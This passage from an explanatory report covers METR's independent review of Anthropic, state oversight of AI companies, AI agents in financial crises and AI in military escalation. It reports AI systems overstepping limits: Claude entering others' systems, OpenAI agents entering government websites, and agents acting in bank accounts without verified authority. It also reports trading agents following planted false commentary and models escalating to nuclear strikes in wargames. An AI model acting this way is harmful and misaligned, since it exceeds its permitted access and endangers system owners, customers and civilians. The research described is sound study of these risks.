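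METR's review of Anthropic's internal report found weaknesses that readers of the public report could not have seen, so it was useful for both finding out and judging. But it was limited because METR worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing.

By then Anthropic had agreed to wider access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six evaluators moved into its offices and can publish without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still redact confidential information, and it did so in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic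 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers.

That reason may be sincere, since publishing a faster way to build AI could intensify the race. But it means the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it cannot see. METR's conclusions did not always favour the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

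Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious for the final two steps, since METR cannot order anything, but it matters less for finding out what happened. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth case of Claude entering someone else's systems, which the company's own earlier scan had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

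Better access alone would not show whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to seize control. Even a government inspector with the power to close the laboratory would face the same problem.

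### How far the asymmetry holds

In 2026, the US government could stop a company much more easily than anyone could stop the government. The Commerce Department forced two models off the market without waiting for a court or a new law, while Anthropic needed months of litigation to win a partial victory against the Pentagon. But the government's power over companies depended on its willingness to use it. The administration acted forcefully against Anthropic in June but accepted self-policing in September, days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had entered government websites. A government may not want to stop a company, even when it should, if it wants to lead the world in AI or relies on that company's models for its army.

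Companies also provide a check on government. Anthropic's usage limits and OpenAI's classifiers gave someone outside the Pentagon a chance to notice a forbidden use and object. If a government built and ran its own models, it would remove both that check and the danger Katsas described. Its employees could still object, but those working on classified projects could face prosecution for telling the public.

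A government also has many parts, and elections can change which of them cooperate. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, which could make the licensing framework public. New legislation would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The midterms may therefore do more to help Congress investigate than to help it order a halt.

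In China, power between the government and companies is almost entirely one-sided. The James Madison Institute notes that the government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what content those products may produce. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators can also act without warning, as they did in 2020 when they halted the financial company Ant Group's enormous share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

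This power does not guarantee oversight of the most serious risks. The 2023 rules do not cover generative AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not apply to a laboratory that ran a dangerous model only internally, though officials have many informal ways to intervene.

The Chinese state has few independent overseers. The Communist Party leads the legislature and the courts, and citizens cannot vote it out. They can sue government agencies over some decisions, but courts do not accept cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The party's discipline commission investigates officials, including very powerful ones, but it answers to the party's leadership. If that leadership approved a reckless military AI project, no domestic institution would have clear authority to stop it.

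Other states are the remaining check. The United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and China can retaliate through trade, but these measures slow a project without letting anyone inspect it. Smaller countries have even less power. Australians could not vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI, and their own government learned of the Medicare intrusion months after it happened.

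## How AI agents could cause a market crash or a bank run

AI agents could start a financial crisis by making the same bad trades at once, withdrawing deposits faster than banks can raise cash, or helping attackers disable technology that many firms share. Markets could also crash if investors lost confidence in AI companies, even if no AI system did anything wrong.

Nearly all the evidence on agents comes from simulations. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that generative AI was not yet in wide use for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He was still worried enough to give a fourth speech on AI in a year, *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 87% of the people the Fed surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk to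 the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how likely a crisis is, and respondents' worries ranged from cyberattacks to a fall in AI companies' earnings.

### Traders who use similar models

Markets can absorb many individual mistakes because one trader who pays too much roughly cancels out another who pays too little. The mistakes stop cancelling out when traders make the same ones. Economists call it *herding* when many traders or depositors do the same thing at once because they share a signal, a model or a fear.

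Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put this into a formula. They split each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder that does not. Suppose there are N agents, each remainder has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' remainders is ρ. The variance of the average remainder is then:

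(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The variance of the average across N agents is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N². As more agents trade, the variances' contribution shrinks towards zero, while the covariances' contribution approaches ρσ².

For the models they tested, Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. Their formula then gives:

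| Number of agents | Variance if agents err independently | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1 million | Almost 0 | 0.0100 |

The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so a million of these agents together would still have a typical error about 70% as large as one agent's.

Ross and colleagues got these figures by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then compared the remaining trading across all 21 pairs of models. It was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a bank might gain little safety by choosing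 a different supplier from its rivals.

That last conclusion is weakly supported, because only a few of the 21 pairs can have shared a supplier. The link with capability is stronger, but each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The remainder also includes some sensible behaviour. For example, two models that both bought after a well-founded analyst upgrade would count as correlated, although neither made a mistake.

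Similar behaviour among AI agents can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With only AI agents trading, the average error was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously.

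The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders, and adding more AI agents increased the errors further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was harmless.

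This test was severe. The messages told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents may have been obeying instructions as much as making a mistake. They had no way to check the claim, and nobody in the market had both better information and the money to bet against them. In a real market, a hedge fund that spotted the error could profit by correcting it.

Still, false news has moved real markets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered once people learned the story was false. An attacker who could feed a lasting and more plausible falsehood to many trading agents might do more damage. Barr gave a similar warning about manipulated inputs and flaws that several systems share.

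### Agents that withdraw deposits

Banks are vulnerable to runs because they promise depositors their money on demand but invest most of it in loans and bonds that pay later. If too many people withdraw at once, a bank has to sell those investments cheaply, which can ruin an otherwise sound bank. Each depositor therefore has a good reason to withdraw before the others do. In March 2023, depositors asked Silicon Valley Bank for more than $40 billion in one day.

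*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests whether AI agents would avoid this trap. Its simulation, FRAIL, has a bank with 15 depositors, all run by the same language model. The bank starts with 15 units of deposits, 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 if the bank holds it to the end, but 0.85 if the bank sells it early. For each unit deposited, a depositor gets 1 by withdrawing early, or 1.114 by staying to the end if the bank survives.

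With these numbers, the bank can lose about 8.5 units of deposits, or 57%, before it owes more than it owns. If it fails just after losing nine units, the depositors who stayed get about 0.82 per unit. A depositor choosing between leaving now and staying to the end should therefore stay if it thinks the bank has more than about a 61% chance of survival. The right choice depends on whether the depositor expects the others to run.

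FRAIL also includes a borrower with eight creditors whose loans fall due before most of the borrower's assets pay out. Each creditor can demand repayment or extend its loan by one round. Fu and colleagues ran both games five times with each of seven models, and then tried three ways for agents to commit to staying:

| Arrangement | Banks that failed | Borrowers that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 77% | 83% |
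| Bank or borrower pays agents to commit | 46% | 49% |
| Bank or borrower asks for unpaid commitments | 29% | 37% |
| Depositors or creditors form a coalition | 26% | 43% |

Without an agreement, the bank failed every time with four of the seven models: GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-flash. DeepSeek's model always saved the bank but always drove the borrower into default, so a model that did well in one situation did not necessarily do well in the other. Coalitions worked very well for most models, and all nine banks that still failed had depositors controlled by one of the two GPT models.

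Commitments helped most when agents made them early, because agents outside the coalition could see that withdrawals were slowing and had less reason to leave. But part of the improvement was automatic, because the simulation blocked committed agents from withdrawing. Unpaid commitments probably did better than paid ones because payments added to what the bank owed, which led it to offer fewer payments.

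The design made runs easier to start because each agent gave a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing to stay or leave, and a random draw then determined the result. If every depositor gave a probability of 7% in each of the 12 rounds, about 58% of them would leave by the end, enough on average to sink the bank. But the agents' average stated probability without an agreement rose towards 53%, so while randomness may have started some runs, the agents' response made them worse.

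Fu and colleagues also set the bank's finances close to a tipping point, where failure without coordination was likely but not certain. The failure rate therefore does not predict how often real banks would fail, and it does not show that AI agents are worse than people, because no people played the game. When the researchers gave four of the models a bank with better returns and more cash, only 3 of 20 banks survived, so the banks were fragile under more than one set of numbers.

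Unlike FRAIL's agents, many real depositors are not paying attention, which can slow a run. A person may take days to notice bad news about a bank, and might not bother to move their money for a slightly better interest rate. Barr warned that AI agents could spot signs of trouble or better rates elsewhere and move deposits automatically. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞, 2026) reported his concern that this could make a run happen within minutes. He also said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation that the banks could verify.

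### Why other agents ignored the crowd

Some AI agents have herded less than human professionals. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a trading experiment that originally used 32 finance professionals in London. Each trader received a private hint, correct 70% of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and could see what earlier traders had done.

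AI agents followed their own hints in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of their hints in no more than 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the AI agents did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

In one version, ignoring the crowd was clearly correct, because every purchase raised the price by the full value of what the buyer's hint revealed. After two purchases, the price was about 84. A trader with a bad hint should have valued the asset at 70 and sold.

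In another version, the market maker, who sets the price, thought there was probably no news about the asset, so it raised the price more slowly. Hansen and Lee's formulas put the price at about 58 after two purchases. An informed trader with a bad hint should have valued the asset at about 69, so it should have followed the crowd and bought. The AI agents often missed such opportunities. Once the researchers told them when herding would be profitable, they herded at the right times, though still reluctantly.

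These findings are compatible with FRAIL because depositors' withdrawals can cause the bank failure they fear. In the trading experiment, the asset is worth 0 or 100 no matter how many people sell it. In FRAIL, each withdrawal after the first few forces the bank to sell assets at a loss, which makes it riskier for the remaining depositors to stay. An agent may therefore be wise to ignore other traders in the experiment but may lose money if it ignores a bank run.

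They are also compatible with the results on correlated trading, because agents can act alike without copying each other. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, and wrong hints tend to cancel out across a market. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, so the agents all made the same mistake by relying on it. Hansen and Lee deliberately left out the danger of many firms using similar models.

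One of their extra tests gives some evidence of that danger. When green stood for a bad hint and red for a good one, the agents made very few rational choices, apparently because they had learned the usual meanings of those colours from human writing. Other models trained on similar text could easily share such habits, which would be hard to notice until an unusual situation confused all of them at once.

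### Attacks on shared technology

Banks, insurers and exchanges often rely on the same few cloud and software companies, so a single failure can interrupt many of them even without an attack. The Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, an online finance company, and services at several other firms. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused much wider disruption in July 2024.

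The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also runs the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers in a letter published on 31 August 2026 that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. According to the FSB's summary, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), he thought this could undermine confidence across the whole financial system. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models.

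A cyberattack can turn into a financial crisis if firms cannot make payments or work out who owes what. Customers who cannot reach their money may try to withdraw it as soon as service returns, and other banks may stop lending to the affected firms. Losing data is especially dangerous because even a bank with plenty of assets cannot safely reopen without accurate records.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that attacks are also more worthwhile when firms' AI agents run on the same underlying model. If finding a way into the model costs an attacker $10 million and each firm that uses it yields $1 million, the attacker would lose $5 million by attacking five firms but make a profit of $90 million by attacking 100. Each firm also has too little reason to protect itself, because it does not bear the damage its failure would do to others.

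### If AI investment disappoints

Investors could also cause a crash by deciding that AI companies will earn less than they had expected. The companies' models might work well but cost too much to run. A crash like this would originate in the AI industry and belongs in the comparison between profit-driven and state-controlled AI, but more reliable or better-aligned systems would not necessarily prevent it.

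Borrowing makes such a fall more dangerous. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, has borrowed $50 to buy them, and must keep its debt to no more than half the value of its holdings. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $80, but the fund still owes $50. It has to sell $20 of shares, a quarter of what it has left, and use the money to repay debt. If many funds do this at the same time, prices fall further and force more sales.

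*FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) reports Bailey's concern that borrowing in stock markets, high valuations, dependence on a few companies and optimism about AI could together make a market fall worse. Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, warned that AI funding is spreading from shares into debt. Losses could then reach lenders who never intended to invest in AI.

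Some of the commitments are also hard to see. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets have passed $3 trillion and grown faster than their recorded debt. Complicated financing can make it hard to tell who would bear the losses. Barr compared the borrowing to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which ended with many bankruptcies but left behind cables that stayed in use.

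AI agents could make such a crash worse even if they did not cause it. If AI shares fell suddenly, every trading agent would receive that signal at the same time, and agents managing deposits might start to avoid banks that had lent heavily to data centres.

### What financial safeguards can stop

*Circuit breakers* are rules that halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause in one futures market was enough for prices to begin recovering. People can use a pause to expose a false story or switch off a faulty program.

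Pauses can also frighten traders into selling early. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, during which it closed the market twice. Hansen and Lee distinguish between herding that comes from panic, which a pause may calm, and herding that reflects a real weakness, such as a bank with too little capital. In the second case, traders will probably start selling again when the market reopens.

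Slowing withdrawals has a similar limit. In FRAIL, each bank could pay out at most a quarter of its original deposits per round, but most still failed. The delay gave depositors no new reason to stay.

Deposit insurance gives depositors a reason to stay. With a guarantee of 1 for each unit deposited, depositors who stayed in FRAIL's bank would get 1.114 per unit if it survived and 1 if it failed. Staying would never pay less than withdrawing, so they would have no reason to fear a run. Fu and colleagues included no such guarantee, which is a major difference from most households' accounts.

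The United States insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. More than 90% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured, many of them held by technology companies, so most of its deposits were still vulnerable to a run. An AI agent could protect customers by spreading their savings across several banks to stay below the limit. But insurance does not stop an agent from moving money to earn a better interest rate, and a bank can lose a lot of deposits that way even if everyone thinks it is sound.

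A central bank can help by lending cash against assets that a bank would otherwise have to sell cheaply. If FRAIL's bank could borrow against its long-term assets, it could pay every depositor 1 per unit and still have about 3 units left after repaying the loan, before interest. A loan would not rescue a bank whose assets were really worth less than its debts, and it takes time to arrange. Silicon Valley Bank was not properly prepared to borrow from the Fed when its depositors left, and a run lasting minutes would leave a bank much less time.

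Banks may therefore need to do more before a crisis because of agents, such as placing assets with the central bank and testing that they can borrow. Barr also asked for technical controls on agents and clear evidence that a customer has approved a particular action. A bank that can verify an agent's authority could delay suspicious transfers without stopping every customer. It would still have to honour withdrawals that customers had authorised.

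Money is less useful after a cyberattack, because a central-bank loan cannot restore lost records. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and circuit breakers cannot remove the danger of an irreversible event, so firms should limit their dependence on any one model beforehand. Their conclusion rests largely on the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. The argument is persuasive for an attack that destroys data in seconds, but less so for a bad trade that an exchange can cancel.

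None of these safeguards can make an overvalued AI company worth what investors paid for it. Central-bank lending could stop forced sales from spreading to healthy assets, and insurance could protect ordinary depositors, but shareholders would still lose their money. Rescuing them as well would encourage more reckless investment.

### Which of these harms depend on profit

In finance, the profit motive that matters is often that of the AI's user rather than its developer. A hedge fund that rented its model from a public laboratory would still want to beat the market. Putting AI development under government control would not stop traders from herding unless the government also changed how they could use the models.

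The risk from trading does depend partly on the profit motive. Ross and colleagues point out that every firm wants the most capable model, even if a more varied mix would make the market safer. Hansen and Lee's agents herded more when the researchers guided them towards the most profitable choices. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which studied language models trading in simulated markets, warns that agents seeking the highest earnings may increase volatility. Barr worries that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, which a trader has more reason to do if it keeps the gains.

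But public pension funds and state-owned banks can make correlated mistakes too. A government that required them all to use one national model could raise ρ in the formula even if none of them was trying to maximise profit. A competitive market lets firms choose different models, although Ross and colleagues' results suggest that the best ones may behave alike.

Depositors run on a bank mainly to avoid a loss, so a charity or a town council has as much reason as a hedge fund to withdraw its money from a failing bank. The exception is an agent that moves deposits to earn slightly more interest.

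Cyberattacks don't require a profit motive. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It disabled banks in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. It spread partly by using code from the US National Security Agency, which had lost control of its hacking tools. A company competing for customers might release a dangerous AI model too early, but a security agency could build one in secret and then fail to secure it.

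A crash in AI investment depends most on profit, because it requires investors to have overpaid for future earnings. A government could also waste hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and its taxpayers would bear the loss. But that loss would be less likely to set off widespread forced selling, unless the government had funded the project through the same heavily indebted private companies.

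## How AI could turn a crisis into a war

AI could help turn a crisis into a war by recommending force too readily, leaving leaders less time to check a warning, making it harder for each side to read the other's signals, or operating weapons that attack without a new human decision. Nobody has shown that AI has started a war in any of these ways. The United States relied on AI in its 2026 campaign against Iran, but President Trump ordered the attack, so the campaign is mainly evidence about speed and mistakes once a war has begun. Most of the evidence on what AI systems would advise before a war comes from simulations.

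### How a crisis gets worse

An AI system can influence a decision to use force without the authority to make it. Suppose a president's staff use a language model to summarise intelligence and draft options. If the model tends to include a military strike and leave out a diplomatic offer, the president chooses from a slanted list. Several departments might also use the same model, so their officials could give the president advice that has the same slant but appears independent.

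Lack of time is dangerous because a single warning is often wrong. Suppose leaders in a tense crisis think there is a 5% chance that the other side is launching an attack, and a warning system then reports one. The system detects 95% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no attack. The chance that an attack is really under way is:

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

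If a second, independent system with the same accuracy confirms the report, the chance rises to 95%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls back to 5%. A leader with no time for the second check has to act on a 50% chance. The second check is much less useful if both systems learned from the same data, because they may make the same mistake.

In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. AI could give someone in his position more time by analysing the evidence faster. But the extra time helps only if leaders spend it checking, and they may feel they have to act sooner if their rival has become faster too.

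Governments in a crisis also communicate through actions such as moving ships or putting bombers on alert. The other side has to guess whether such a move is a bluff, a precaution or preparation for an attack. AI adds the possibility that a machine made the move by mistake, and the government responsible may struggle to prove that this is what happened.

Autonomous weapons carry out decisions people made earlier, perhaps before the situation changed. If two such systems meet, each may treat the other's response as a new attack, as in the "flash war" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A government might even want to give up some control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them. An automated threat could therefore deter an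 attack, but after a false alarm, nobody might be able to call off the response.

### What the United States used in Iran

The Pentagon's main AI system in the Iran campaign was the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. The software then ranks the weapons that could reach a target, comparing time, distance and fuel. An operator can order the strike from the same screen.

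Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, even as the company and the Pentagon fought over its terms of use. A language model lets analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary language. It can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and help draft courses of action. Accounts of Claude's part in choosing targets differ. The Decoder relayed a Washington Post report that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be right, since Claude is only one part of Maven.

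The system is fast. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After a strike, the software can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Targeting with AI also needs far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours straight, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, compared with 48 hours for a staff of 2,000. Real campaigns have more than one cell and prepare many targets in advance, so these figures are not estimates for Iran, but they show how an army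 could lose most of its human scrutiny while keeping a person in charge of every strike.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but older figures give some reason to doubt this. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has improved since then, and analysts can correct its labels if they have time to check them.

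### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children, and other counts exceed 170.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Officials said in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials described the findings to Bloomberg in September, and Chennamkulath (2026) summarises their account in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. At least some analysts had noticed signs of civilian use at the school, including its separate walls and playground,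 but this information never reached the main targeting database. The inquiry also identified shortened timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

So people seem to have made the original mistake, and a faster process left less chance of catching it. Militaries made similar mistakes before they had such tools. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Lawfare argues that the problem at Minab was the Pentagon's practices, not whether it had used AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

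The mistake at Minab happened during a war that had already begun. A similar mistake during a crisis could kill a rival's citizens and lead to demands for retaliation, although governments can choose not to retaliate. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed the bombing partly on outdated maps. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but China did not respond with force. Leaders had days to talk, though, and they might not have that time if both armies were choosing targets at Maven's speed.

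Fast targeting may also make leaders too confident. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that he had few targets left on his list, yet Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A government that expects AI to help it win quickly might be more willing to start a war, though no public evidence shows that this expectation decided Trump's order.

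### Three models in a nuclear crisis

By 2024, researchers were testing language models in wargames. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

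Payne's own study, published in February 2026, is much more detailed. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

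In every turn, both models went through the same steps:

- They assessed the situation, their opponent's honesty and their own judgement.
- They predicted the opponent's next move.
- They announced an intention, called the signal, and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting position. Another 11 applied diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure. The remaining ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw a description of each option but not its score, which was between −95 and 1,000. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

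| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won against rivals, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages cover 14 performances by each model, including both sides of its game against itself. Tactical weapons are those a side uses against military targets in a limited area. The first row may overstate their use because it also includes models that only made a threat, if that threat ranked above a tactical strike.

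No model chose any of the eight concessions, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 45 of about 650 choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It reached the tactical level in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It was also much more successful with a deadline, partly because its opponents had come to predict restraint.

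All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases resulted from the game's accident rule. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, even an announcement, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The game told only the affected model that the change was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

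The accident rate of 10% per nuclear action is invented, but it shows how a small risk adds up over a long crisis. At that rate, a side that takes ten nuclear actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. In Payne's tournament, 86% of games had at least one accident.

The models were also poor at judging how dangerous their opponents were. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 60–70% of its more serious actions went beyond its signals, and opponents did not learn to expect this. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but predicted only another threat just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Threats did little to calm opponents. After a nuclear action of any kind, the other side reduced its level of force only 25% of the time, and after tactical nuclear use or anything more severe, only 18%.

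### How the rules encouraged escalation

The scoring explains some of this behaviour. A side gained territory by choosing a more violent action than its opponent, and the scoring did not reward peace. Threats against cities also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made that first use more valuable. A model that tried to win could do well by escalating even when a sensible government would have made an offer instead.

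The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant that the enemy would overthrow the government and imprison or execute its leaders. Both scenarios had deadlines, so the threat of destruction, rather than time pressure, may explain part of GPT-5.2's change. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario. Still, GPT-5.2 also reached tactical nuclear use or higher in a deadline contest over mineral deposits, where its country's survival was not at stake.

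The test of signals also has a weakness, because a model saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, after the action had happened. A warning of an immediate attack therefore gave the other side no chance to back down. In a real crisis, a leader can send a private message and wait for an answer.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. This training may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid force until defeat looked certain. If so, a model could pass a safety test under calm conditions and fail under pressure. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the explanation, and the evidence comes from only 14 performances in seven scenarios.

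### Asking the same question many times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations and asked what a government should do. Of these, 76 were about escalation, 25 about arms control, 25 about stopping another country's nuclear programme, and 25 about acquiring nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences about the danger to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

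In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear force less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The advice was unstable, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore sometimes get it by asking again. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

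The nuclear rate also varied with the country the models advised. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The models sometimes mentioned real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so these may explain some of the difference. Telling the models that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect. It raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant increase for the other five.

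A model's advice on escalation also did not reliably predict its advice on preventing a crisis. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements in 69% of answers. That result may depend on the answer choices offered. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

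### Why the two tests disagree

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne counts a whole game if a model crosses a line even once, while Jensen and colleagues count each answer separately. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had the same chance p of crossing the line on each turn, and turns were independent, its chance of crossing at least once would be:

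1 − (1 − p)^16

Putting the benchmark's rates into this formula gives a rough comparison:

| | Single answers in the benchmark | Expected over 16 turns | Payne's games |
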